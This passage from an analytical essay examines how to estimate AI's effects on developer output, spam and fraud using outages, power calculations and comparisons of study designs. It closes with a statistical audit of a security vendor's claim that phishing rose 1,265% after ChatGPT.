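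None of the Italian GitHub studies had data on who used ChatGPT, so their estimates can't be converted into an effect on the work that involved it. If 30% of the work had involved ChatGPT, the 6.4% fall in output would imply a fall of about 21% in that work. If the share had been 60%, the implied fall would be about 11%.

### Little room for improvement

The group in Hua's study merged between 90.5% and 94.6% of its pull requests within seven days in every phase. About 8% went unmerged during the suspension, so even a perfect model could have raised the merge rate by only about 8 points. An increase of 4.3 points, the top of the confidence interval, would mean that access to Fable 5 cut the number of unmerged pull requests by about half. A small change in the merge rate is therefore compatible with a large reduction in unmerged pull requests.

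A merge is also weak evidence of quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the person who opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Hua also looked at the share merged within one hour, which had more room to rise because it started at about 75%. The estimated change was zero, but the interval ran from −5.8 to +5.8 points, so it doesn't rule out a rise or fall of several points.

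Hua thinks the merge rate hardly changed because developers mostly give AI tasks that the older model can already do. That is plausible, and the affected developers did not open fewer pull requests during the suspension. A separate analysis of five ordinary model upgrades found a change of −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2), which is more precise, although those developers chose when to switch. But the data do not fully support the paper's title, because Fable 5 could have saved developers an hour on every task without changing whether they merged the result.

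### What a short interruption misses

An interruption of hours or weeks can't reveal effects that take years to appear. A company won't hire more junior programmers because a model is unavailable for 19 days. People also keep what a tool has already taught them. A developer who learned a programming language with ChatGPT can still write in it during a ban, so studying the ban would miss that benefit.

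Some losses may be larger at first than later. People who have organised their work around a chatbot need time to find another method, and a short ban ends before they do. A permanent ban might therefore do less harm per week than the first week suggests.

When users can switch to another tool, an interruption measures only how much better the unavailable tool is than the next best one. Lee quotes Cheng as saying that large financial institutions use several AI tools, so an outage at one would not necessarily stop them. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic on outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A researcher with data like these could compare times when one service was down with times when several were.

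Use may also not fully recover after access to a tool returns, which weakens the second half of a reversal design. Fable 5's share returned to only 26.9%. Some developers may have become used to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic had also released Sonnet 5 the day before access returned, and until 7 July subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5.

A randomised experiment can avoid some of these problems. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a study that randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI for either one day or two weeks. Participants agreed to give up all AI products, not just one. However, the study included only people willing to stop for $40 a week, and it can't show what happens when everyone around them loses AI too. It also probably can't measure effects on fraud, because fraudsters are unlikely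 to volunteer.

### Testing for effects on spam and fraud

An outage could help show whether criminals depend on a particular AI service. An email security company could count the malicious messages sent each hour and compare the counts during each outage with those for the same hours in the weeks before and after. Complaints to agencies would be much less useful because victims may report a scam weeks later. Complaints might also fall during an outage because victims who use the chatbot to write them would lose access to it.

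The clearest prediction is that the number of newly worded messages should fall during the outage and recover afterwards, if criminals generate them with the missing service. Exact copies of older messages can serve as a negative control because they don't require a model. Replies might also become slower in scams that involve long conversations. The researcher should also count messages in the hours after the service returns, since a burst then would suggest that the outage had only delayed some of the spam.

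The company would also have to check that its filter doesn't rely on the same AI service. If it does, the filter may catch fewer messages during the outage, and the count would fall even if criminals sent as many as before.

Any drop is likely to be small. Its size is roughly

share of spam written by AI × provider's share of that spam × share written just before sending × share whose senders can't switch.

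AI wrote about 51% of the spam in Barracuda's data by April 2025. Suppose that one provider's models wrote 40% of the AI-written messages, that criminals generated half of those just before sending them, and that a quarter of the senders had no alternative. An outage at that provider would then reduce spam by 0.51 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25, or about 2.6%. A researcher would need to combine data from many outages to detect a drop that small.

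Open-weight models weaken the test further, because neither an outage nor a government order affects criminals who run one on their own computers. Those who normally use a commercial service can keep an open model as a backup. As open models improve, more criminals will be able to switch, and the expected drop in spam will shrink even if AI writes more of it.

If spam stayed constant during an outage, that would suggest that spammers can manage without that provider for a few hours. This would matter to a regulator deciding whether to suspend a single service, but it would not show that AI has no effect on spam. A clear fall followed by a recovery would be more informative, because it would mean that some spammers relied on the service and had no good substitute ready.

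## Testing an estimate and choosing a design

A drop of 2.6% in spam would disappear in the ordinary variation of most weekly counts. Researchers can find this out before they collect any data by calculating the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true change that a study would reliably find, usually with 80% probability. For a comparison of the average count in the n weeks before a launch with the average in the n weeks after it,

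minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × weekly noise × √(2/n).

Weekly noise is the standard deviation of the weekly count, as a percentage of its average. Multiplying it by √(2/n) gives the standard error of the difference. The multiplier 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80% of estimates to be significant. With 26 weeks on each side and noise of 10%, the smallest detectable effect is 7.8%.

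| Study with 26 weeks on each side and 10% noise | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|
| Two averages, independent weeks | 8% |
| The same, with autocorrelation of 0.6 | 16% |
| Independent weeks, with a trend line fitted on each side | 16% |
| Independent weeks, minus a comparison series with unrelated noise | 11% |
| Independent weeks, minus a comparison series whose noise has a correlation of 0.8 with the first | 5% |

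Autocorrelation of 0.6 doubles the minimum detectable effect because 26 weeks of data then carry about as much information as 6.5 independent weeks. Fitting a trend line on each side of the launch date, as an interrupted time series does, also doubles it, because the method has to estimate two slopes as well as two levels from the same data. Subtracting a comparison series makes the estimate more precise only if its noise has a correlation above 0.5 with the noise in the exposed series. Below that, subtracting it adds more noise than it removes, but may still be worthwhile because it removes bias.

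Halving the 7.8% by collecting more data takes four times as many weeks, or two years on each side of the launch, and dozens of other models come out in that time.

A study that is too small can also overstate an effect when it finds one. If a launch really raises fraud by 3% and the standard error is 2.8%, an estimated rise has to exceed 5.4% to be statistically significant. Any significant rise is then at least 1.8 times the true one, and people are most likely to publish significant results.

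### Why totals hide a single capability

A capability usually affects only part of a count, which dilutes its effect on the total:

rise in the total = affected share × rise within that share.

Only 2.2% of complaints to the FBI mentioned AI in 2025, so doubling those complaints would raise the total by about 2%. They would have to grow to four and a half times their number to raise it by 7.8%. The AI label misses many cases, but even if AI played a part in 7% of complaints, doubling them would still fall short of the 7.8% minimum. National totals will therefore rarely show the effect of one capability, and a flat total is weak evidence that the capability did no harm.

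An effect is easier to detect in a narrower category of complaints. Suppose an agency receives 20,000 complaints a week, 200 of them about callers who pose as a relative in an emergency, and a voice-cloning tool raises those 200 by 30%. Every count has 10% noise from changes in reporting, plus chance variation with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the count.

| Complaints counted | Per week | Weekly noise | Minimum detectable effect | Effect of the tool |
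|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fraud | 20,000 | 10% | 8% | 0.3% |
| Emergency calls | 200 | 12% | 10% | 30% |
| Emergency calls in one small state | 5 | 46% | 36% | 30% |

The middle row is the only one in which the study would probably find the effect. Narrowing further makes finding it less likely, because a count of five complaints a week varies too much by chance.

Narrow categories are also more sensitive to relabelling. If the agency's staff began filing 60 complaints a week as "emergency call" instead of "other impostor", the "emergency call" count would rise by the same 30%. Adding the two categories together would reveal the relabelling, because their total would not change.

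### False positives from searching

An analyst who checks four indicators for each of ten releases, over three windows of perhaps 4, 12 and 26 weeks, runs 120 tests. If no release had any effect, about six tests would still be significant at the 5% level.

Those six will often come in clusters because the tests overlap. One odd month of complaints can make all three windows significant for one release, and also for another release two weeks later. A result that "holds for every window" may therefore reflect a single chance event.

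A written plan prevents much of this. Before the data arrive, it should fix the indicator, the launch date, the window, the scale (levels or ratios), the comparison group, the expected direction and the threshold for each negative control. For a past launch, the analyst may already have seen the series, so a plan written now offers less protection. The analyst can instead make every choice using half of the regions and run the test once on the other half. This guards against chance findings, though an event that affected all the regions could still mislead the analyst.

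A correction for multiple tests accounts for the searching that remains. The simplest, the Bonferroni method, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 120 tests, a p-value must be below 0.05/120, or 0.0004, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 7.8% to about 12%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/120, and accepts the k smallest. If five results have p-values below 0.002, all five pass. The method is designed to keep the share of false findings among the accepted results to 5% on average, so it suits a first screening better than a claim about one release.

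Neither formula accounts for the overlap between the tests. An analyst can do so by repeating the whole search on many sets of ten random dates and recording the largest effect each time. The estimated effect of a real release then has to exceed the largest effects found at random dates.

None of these corrections works if the analyst hides some of the tests. A reader will judge one significant release very differently if ten were tested than if only one was. The report should therefore list every release, indicator and window tried, including those with estimates near zero. The choice of releases can affect the result, as in the studies of bond yields, where the apparent effect of AI releases changed sign depending on whether the list contained closed or open models.

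### The designs side by side

| Design | Needs | Estimates | Most dangerous confounder | Likely bias | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted time series | One long series with steady recording | Departure from the earlier trend | Another event or a recording change near the date | Too large for complaints, because publicity adds reports | Placebo dates, negative controls |
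| Pooled event study | Many launches, an outcome that reacts within days | Average effect of one more release | Other releases inside the window | Towards zero, if the baseline contains an earlier release's effect | Random sets of dates, leaving out one launch at a time |
| Exposed and less exposed groups | Many units, exposure fixed beforehand | Extra change in exposed units | Groups already drifting apart | Same direction as the drift | Placebo dates, limits on the drift |
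| Staggered adoption | Similar groups with different start dates | Effect of access, by time since access | Rollout that follows expected growth | Too large, if growing groups start first | Each group's path before access |
| Synthetic control | One affected series, many donors, years of data | Gap between the series and its weighted donors | Donor contamination | Towards zero, if the tool moves donors the same way | Dropping suspect donors |
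| Ban or outage | Exact times, high uptake, a fast outcome | Short-run loss compared with the next best tool | Hidden access or another service failing too | Towards zero with hidden access, too large with a joint failure | Usage logs, records of other failures, recovery on return |

The signs show the usual direction of bias in studies of harm. A particular study can be biased in the opposite direction, but the signs still help in interpreting a result. If a synthetic control has contaminated donors, an estimate near zero is weak evidence that there was no effect, but contamination is unlikely to explain a large estimate. A rise in an interrupted time series of complaints is less informative than a flat series, which would be fairly good evidence against a large effect if it followed weeks of alarming headlines.

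### From the available data to a design

The order below puts designs with better comparisons earlier:

1. Decide which effect the question concerns. If it is AI's share of a long trend, no launch date can answer it.
2. List every change in how the count came about, with dates. If one falls at the launch and nobody can correct for it, find another indicator.
3. Calculate the minimum detectable effect for the narrowest category that the capability should move. If any plausible effect is smaller, don't run the study.
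4. If somebody assigned access at random, compare the groups directly. If similar groups got access at different dates, use staggered adoption.
5. If everyone got access together but later lost it for a while, and the outcome reacts within hours or days, study the interruption.
6. If neither happened but the data cover many units with different exposure, compare exposed and less exposed groups.
7. If only one series is affected and years of data exist on similar series that the tool barely touches, build a synthetic control.
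8. If there are no suitable comparison series but the outcome reacts within days, pool many launches in an event study.
9. If only one series and one launch remain, use an interrupted time series and describe the result as a change around that date.

A good version of a later design can be better than a poor version of an earlier one. For example, 30 donors that track the affected series for eight years are a stronger basis for a study than two regions with different start dates.

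For the voice-cloning tool, suppose the agency records complaints by state and the tool came out nationwide on one day. The researcher wants to estimate the effect of availability, and the expected effect of 30% exceeds the minimum of 10%. Step 4 fails because no state got the tool later than the others. Step 5 fails because victims complain days or weeks after the call, so a two-hour outage would not show up in the complaints. Comparing states is also a poor option because callers can ring anyone in the country. But the agency also records how the scammer made contact, so step 6 allows the researcher to compare emergency calls with emergency texts and to repeat the comparison at placebo dates in earlier years.

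### What agreement between designs adds

Suppose a design gives a positive result 80% of the time when there is an effect and, because of some weakness, 30% of the time when there isn't. A positive result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 0.80/0.30, or about 2.7. A positive result from a second design with the same error rates but an unrelated weakness raises the factor to 7.1. If the second design fails whenever the first does, the factor stays at 2.7, even if the two regressions look very different.

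Designs that use the same data can share its errors. If the FBI's complaint form changes in a way that affects only the exposed category, an interrupted time series and a synthetic control that both use FBI complaints will both be wrong, but a synthetic control built on bank records would be unaffected. Re-estimating one series with a different noise model, as the study of AbuseIPDB and Chainabuse did, tests only whether the estimate depends on the noise model.

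Designs with opposite biases can bound the true effect even when their estimates disagree. Suppose an interrupted time series gives a rise of 20%, which publicity probably inflates, and a comparison with another category gives 8%, which is probably too low because the tool also affects that category a little. If both judgements about the bias are right, the true effect lies between 8% and 20%, apart from sampling error, and reporting only the 14% average would leave out that range.

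Before treating different results as a contradiction, the researcher should also check that the designs estimate the same quantity. For instance, the effect of a launch in its first months ought to differ from the effect of a ban two years later.

### An audit of the 1,265% claim

*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025), a study of chatbots that waste scammers' time, cites press coverage of SlashNext's 1,265% figure to support its statement that generative AI has greatly amplified phishing. The cited article, Infosecurity Magazine's *Report Links ChatGPT to 1265% Rise in Phishing Emails*, repeats the company's own press release. Both the study and the article therefore rely on a single count by SlashNext, which was advertising its email filter in that release.

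**Baseline.** The announcement uses more than one baseline. The headline gives the rise "since the launch of ChatGPT", while the list of findings gives it "since Q4 2022", a quarter that began two months before the launch. SlashNext also reports a 967% year-on-year rise in credential phishing (attempts to steal passwords), but its data cover only the twelve months from October 2022 to September 2023, and a year-on-year comparison would need figures from outside that period. The announcement includes no earlier quarters, so readers can't see the previous trend, the usual seasonal pattern or the result at any placebo date.

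The last quarter of 2022 may also have been a low point for some kinds of fraud. In APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022*, the security company Fortra recorded 64% fewer business email compromise attacks asking for a wire transfer than in the quarter before. A return to the previous quarter's level would have been a rise of 178%. But wire transfers made up only about 1% of the scams Fortra saw, so this is weak evidence.

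**Population.** SlashNext did not disclose how many messages it scanned, as Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext's 2023 report on phishing* (2023) points out. SlashNext found an average of 31,000 attacks a day. If the count rose 13.65-fold over the year and the middle quarters lay between the first and the last, the baseline was between 3,000 and 7,400 attacks a day. A few large new customers could change a count that small considerably.

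A year earlier, SlashNext (2022) had announced more than 255 million attacks in six months, or about 1.4 million a day. The two reports clearly count different things, since comparing them directly would imply that phishing fell by 98% around the time ChatGPT came out. The earlier total covers email, mobile and browser channels and may count each malicious link separately. Because the units differ, the 2022 report can't be used to fill in the missing trend.

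**Recording.** On 28 February 2023, in the middle of the comparison period, SlashNext launched a new detector. According to SiliconANGLE's *SlashNext debuts generative AI tool for detecting phishing emails* (2023), it generates thousands of variations on known phishing emails to look for matches in incoming mail, and compares each message with the supposed sender's usual writing style. Both techniques should help most with messages that contain no link or attachment, such as a fake request from the boss. Text-based business email compromise made up 68% of the phishing emails in SlashNext's 2023 report.

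Nobody outside the company knows how many more emails the new detector caught. SlashNext advertised 99.9% accuracy both before and after the launch, so that figure doesn't help estimate the change. For example, if the number of protected mailboxes had tripled and the share of malicious emails that the filter recognised had doubled, the remaining increase would be a factor of 13.65 / 6 = 2.28, or a 128% rise.

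**Chance.** A 13-fold rise is far above any minimum detectable effect calculated here, but companies' email counts vary by much more than 10%. Vade's *Q3 2023 Phishing and Malware Report*, from another email security company, shows phishing emails rising from 180.4 million in the second quarter of 2023 to 493.2 million in the third. Three consecutive increases of that size would produce a 20-fold rise.

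Selection adds to the problem because many security companies publish such counts and the most alarming ones get the most press coverage. Darktrace, for instance, reported 135% more "novel social engineering attacks" in February 2023 than in January and linked them to ChatGPT. Its measure is better targeted because it is based on unusual language, but two months of data can't establish a trend.

**Uptake.** If human-written phishing had stayed constant and every AI-written email had been an extra one, a 13.65-fold rise would require AI to have written

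1 − 1/13.65 = 93%

of all phishing emails by the third quarter of 2023. In the emails that Barracuda supplied to researchers, AI's share of business email compromise rose slowly and had reached only 14% by April 2025. Suppose it was 10% in the third quarter of 2023. Even if all the AI-written emails were extra ones, they would have raised the total by only 0.10/0.90, or 11%. If the detector missed half of the AI-written messages, the figure would be 25%. Criminals could also have used ChatGPT to write mailing software, which leaves no trace in the wording, but SlashNext's explanation was that they used it to write the messages.

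Three other organisations published independent phishing counts for overlapping periods. APWG counts phishing websites and the distinct subject lines of emails that people forward to it. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* combines several feeds of reported attacks. Cofense, which sells phishing protection, counts credential phishing emails.

| Count | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|
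| SlashNext, phishing emails | Q4 2022 to Q3 2023 | +1,265% |
| APWG, phishing websites | Q4 2022 to Q3 2023 | −26% |
| APWG, distinct subject lines | Q4 2022 to Q3 2023 | −63% |
| Cybercrime Information Center, attacks | May–July to August–October 2023 | −20% |
| Vade, phishing emails | Q2 to Q3 2023 | +173% |
| Cofense, credential phishing emails | Q3 2023, on the previous year | +85% |

APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2023* gives 888,585 attacks for the last quarter of 2022, but the original report for that quarter gives 1,350,037. The higher number equals the sum of the three monthly counts, so the lower one looks like an error. Using the lower number would change the website figure from a 26% fall to a 13% rise, still far from SlashNext's figure.

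Website counts are evidence about credential phishing, which usually sends victims to a fake login page. They can't test the whole claim, because an email that only requests a payment needs no website. If credential phishing emails rose by 967% while websites fell by 26%, there must have been about 14 times as many emails per site. That is possible, since criminals can advertise one site in thousands of messages, but Cofense's figure for the same kind of email, an 85% increase, makes it unlikely for phishing in general.

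The fall in the variety of subject lines is harder to reconcile with SlashNext's explanation. Rewording takes almost no effort with a chatbot, so variety should be one of the first things to increase. APWG received unusually many emails in October 2022, but the fall is still 59% when that month is left out of the baseline. However, the count depends on what people forward, and they may have forwarded less in 2023.

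**Other events.** Freenom's free web addresses accounted for 14% of phishing websites in earlier years. If ending them removed that share, the number of other phishing websites still fell by about 14%. Freenom's share may have been higher just before the shutdown, because APWG traces 60% of the phishing domains with national endings in November 2022 to it. Cofense suggests two causes that require no language model for the rise in credential phishing emails. Criminals had begun to abuse Google AMP, a service for fast-loading web pages, and to put links in QR codes.

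After these checks, it remains credible that SlashNext's filters caught many more malicious emails in late 2023 than a year before, and the counts from Vade and Cofense suggest that some of the increase was real. The attribution to ChatGPT is no longer credible, and SlashNext's later announcements don't support it either. SlashNext's *Alarming spike in phishing, BEC and other message-based attacks*, from 2024, raises the increase since ChatGPT's launch to 4,151%. Compounding the two increases it reports for shorter periods, 856% over twelve months and 341% over the next six, gives almost exactly that figure. The first year's rise would then be 856% instead of 1,265%, unless the company had again changed what it counted.

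SlashNext could settle much of this from its own records by publishing the number of mailboxes it protected each quarter, running the old detector over the whole period, and counting exact copies of phishing emails already circulating before ChatGPT's release. If those copies also increased, the cause would lie in the customers, the detector or the criminals' mailing habits, because resending an old email doesn't require a chatbot.
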